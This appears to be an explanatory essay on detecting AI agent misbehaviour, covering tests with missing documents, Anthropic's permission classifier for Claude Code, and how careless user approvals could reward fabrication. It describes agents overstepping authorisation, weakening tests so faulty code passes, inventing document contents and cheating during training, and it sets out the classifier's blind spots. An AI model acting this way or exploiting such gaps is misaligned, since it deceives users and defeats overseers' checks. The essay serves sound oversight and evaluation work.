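Reviewers should also record misbehaviour separately from ordinary errors. When 2% of summaries are already bad, another wrong notice period means little, but a summary that describes an annex the assistant never opened is a reason to search the logs for similar ones, because even a single case is evidence about how the assistant works.

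Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents with tasks they can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. The contract office could send the assistant a contract that refers to a missing annex. An honest summary would state that the annex is missing. This test takes little work because nobody has to work out the correct answer, but it covers only the failures that the office thinks to set up.

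### A check that doesn't get tired

Software can examine every action an agent takes, without the fatigue that makes people approve requests automatically. Anthropic built such a check for Claude Code, whose users had been accepting 93% of permission requests. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) examines riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

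The check starts with a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
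| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the overreaching actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version that was better overall.

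With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test contains no overreach that everybody overlooked. The classifier may miss more of those cases, which are the ones an office most needs it to catch.

The alarms are less useful when overreach is rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 overreach, the classifier will block about eight of them and about 40 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers this acceptable because the agent usually finds another way to do the task after a block. A person who had to review each alarm would find five out of six false and might start to dismiss them.

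The classifier also doesn't review Claude Code's file reads or its edits inside the user's project, so an agent that weakened a test to make faulty code pass might never trigger a check. In the contract office, inventing the contents of an annex involves no dangerous action. A classifier like this can prevent some damage, but it can't replace auditing the work.

Detecting this misbehaviour may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

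### Whether careless approvals reward the fault

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that when users approve bad work, they could make later models worse as well as failing to stop the work itself. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without reading it properly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour similar plans. Those plans make careless approval easier, which produces more misleading feedback.

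Suppose the contract assistant can't open an annex. It can admit this, or fill the gap with the usual clause, which will be wrong 30% of the time. Users approve 90% of the honest summaries, because some people are annoyed at having to find the annex themselves. They reject an invented clause only when a check shows that it is wrong, and checks catch 80% of the wrong clauses. If users check every summary, they approve 76% of those with invented clauses, so honesty gets the higher reward. If they check only one summary in ten, they approve 97.6%, and inventing the clause gets the higher reward. With these numbers, invention is rewarded more than honesty when users check fewer than about 42% of summaries.

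In this example, the developer can train a dishonest assistant without intending to, just by treating approval as evidence of good work. An office's own approvals matter only if its provider uses them for training or to choose between model versions.

There is little evidence for the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and argue for it without measuring it. The sycophancy episode is the closest real example, because OpenAI believes that training on users' ratings contributed to the fault. But those users were rating answers they liked, and OpenAI's accounts don't indicate that they had stopped checking. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

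Some evidence suggests that rewarded cheating can spread. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That makes it more important to avoid rewarding cheating by accident, but it isn't evidence that careless users cause the cheating, since models can also learn it from automatic scoring that has loopholes, without any human approval.

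Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on approvals of the same kind of work. One copy would learn from the approvals of people who had checked the work against ground truth, and the other from those of people who had been checking only lightly for months. Researchers could then give both copies tasks with missing documents and count how often each invented the contents. If the second copy did so more often, careless approvals would be the likely cause.

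Developers could meanwhile watch for the loop by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues propose but haven't tested. Developers could also train only on approvals of outputs that someone had audited. That would leave far less feedback to learn from, and the auditors would still have to recognise the fault.
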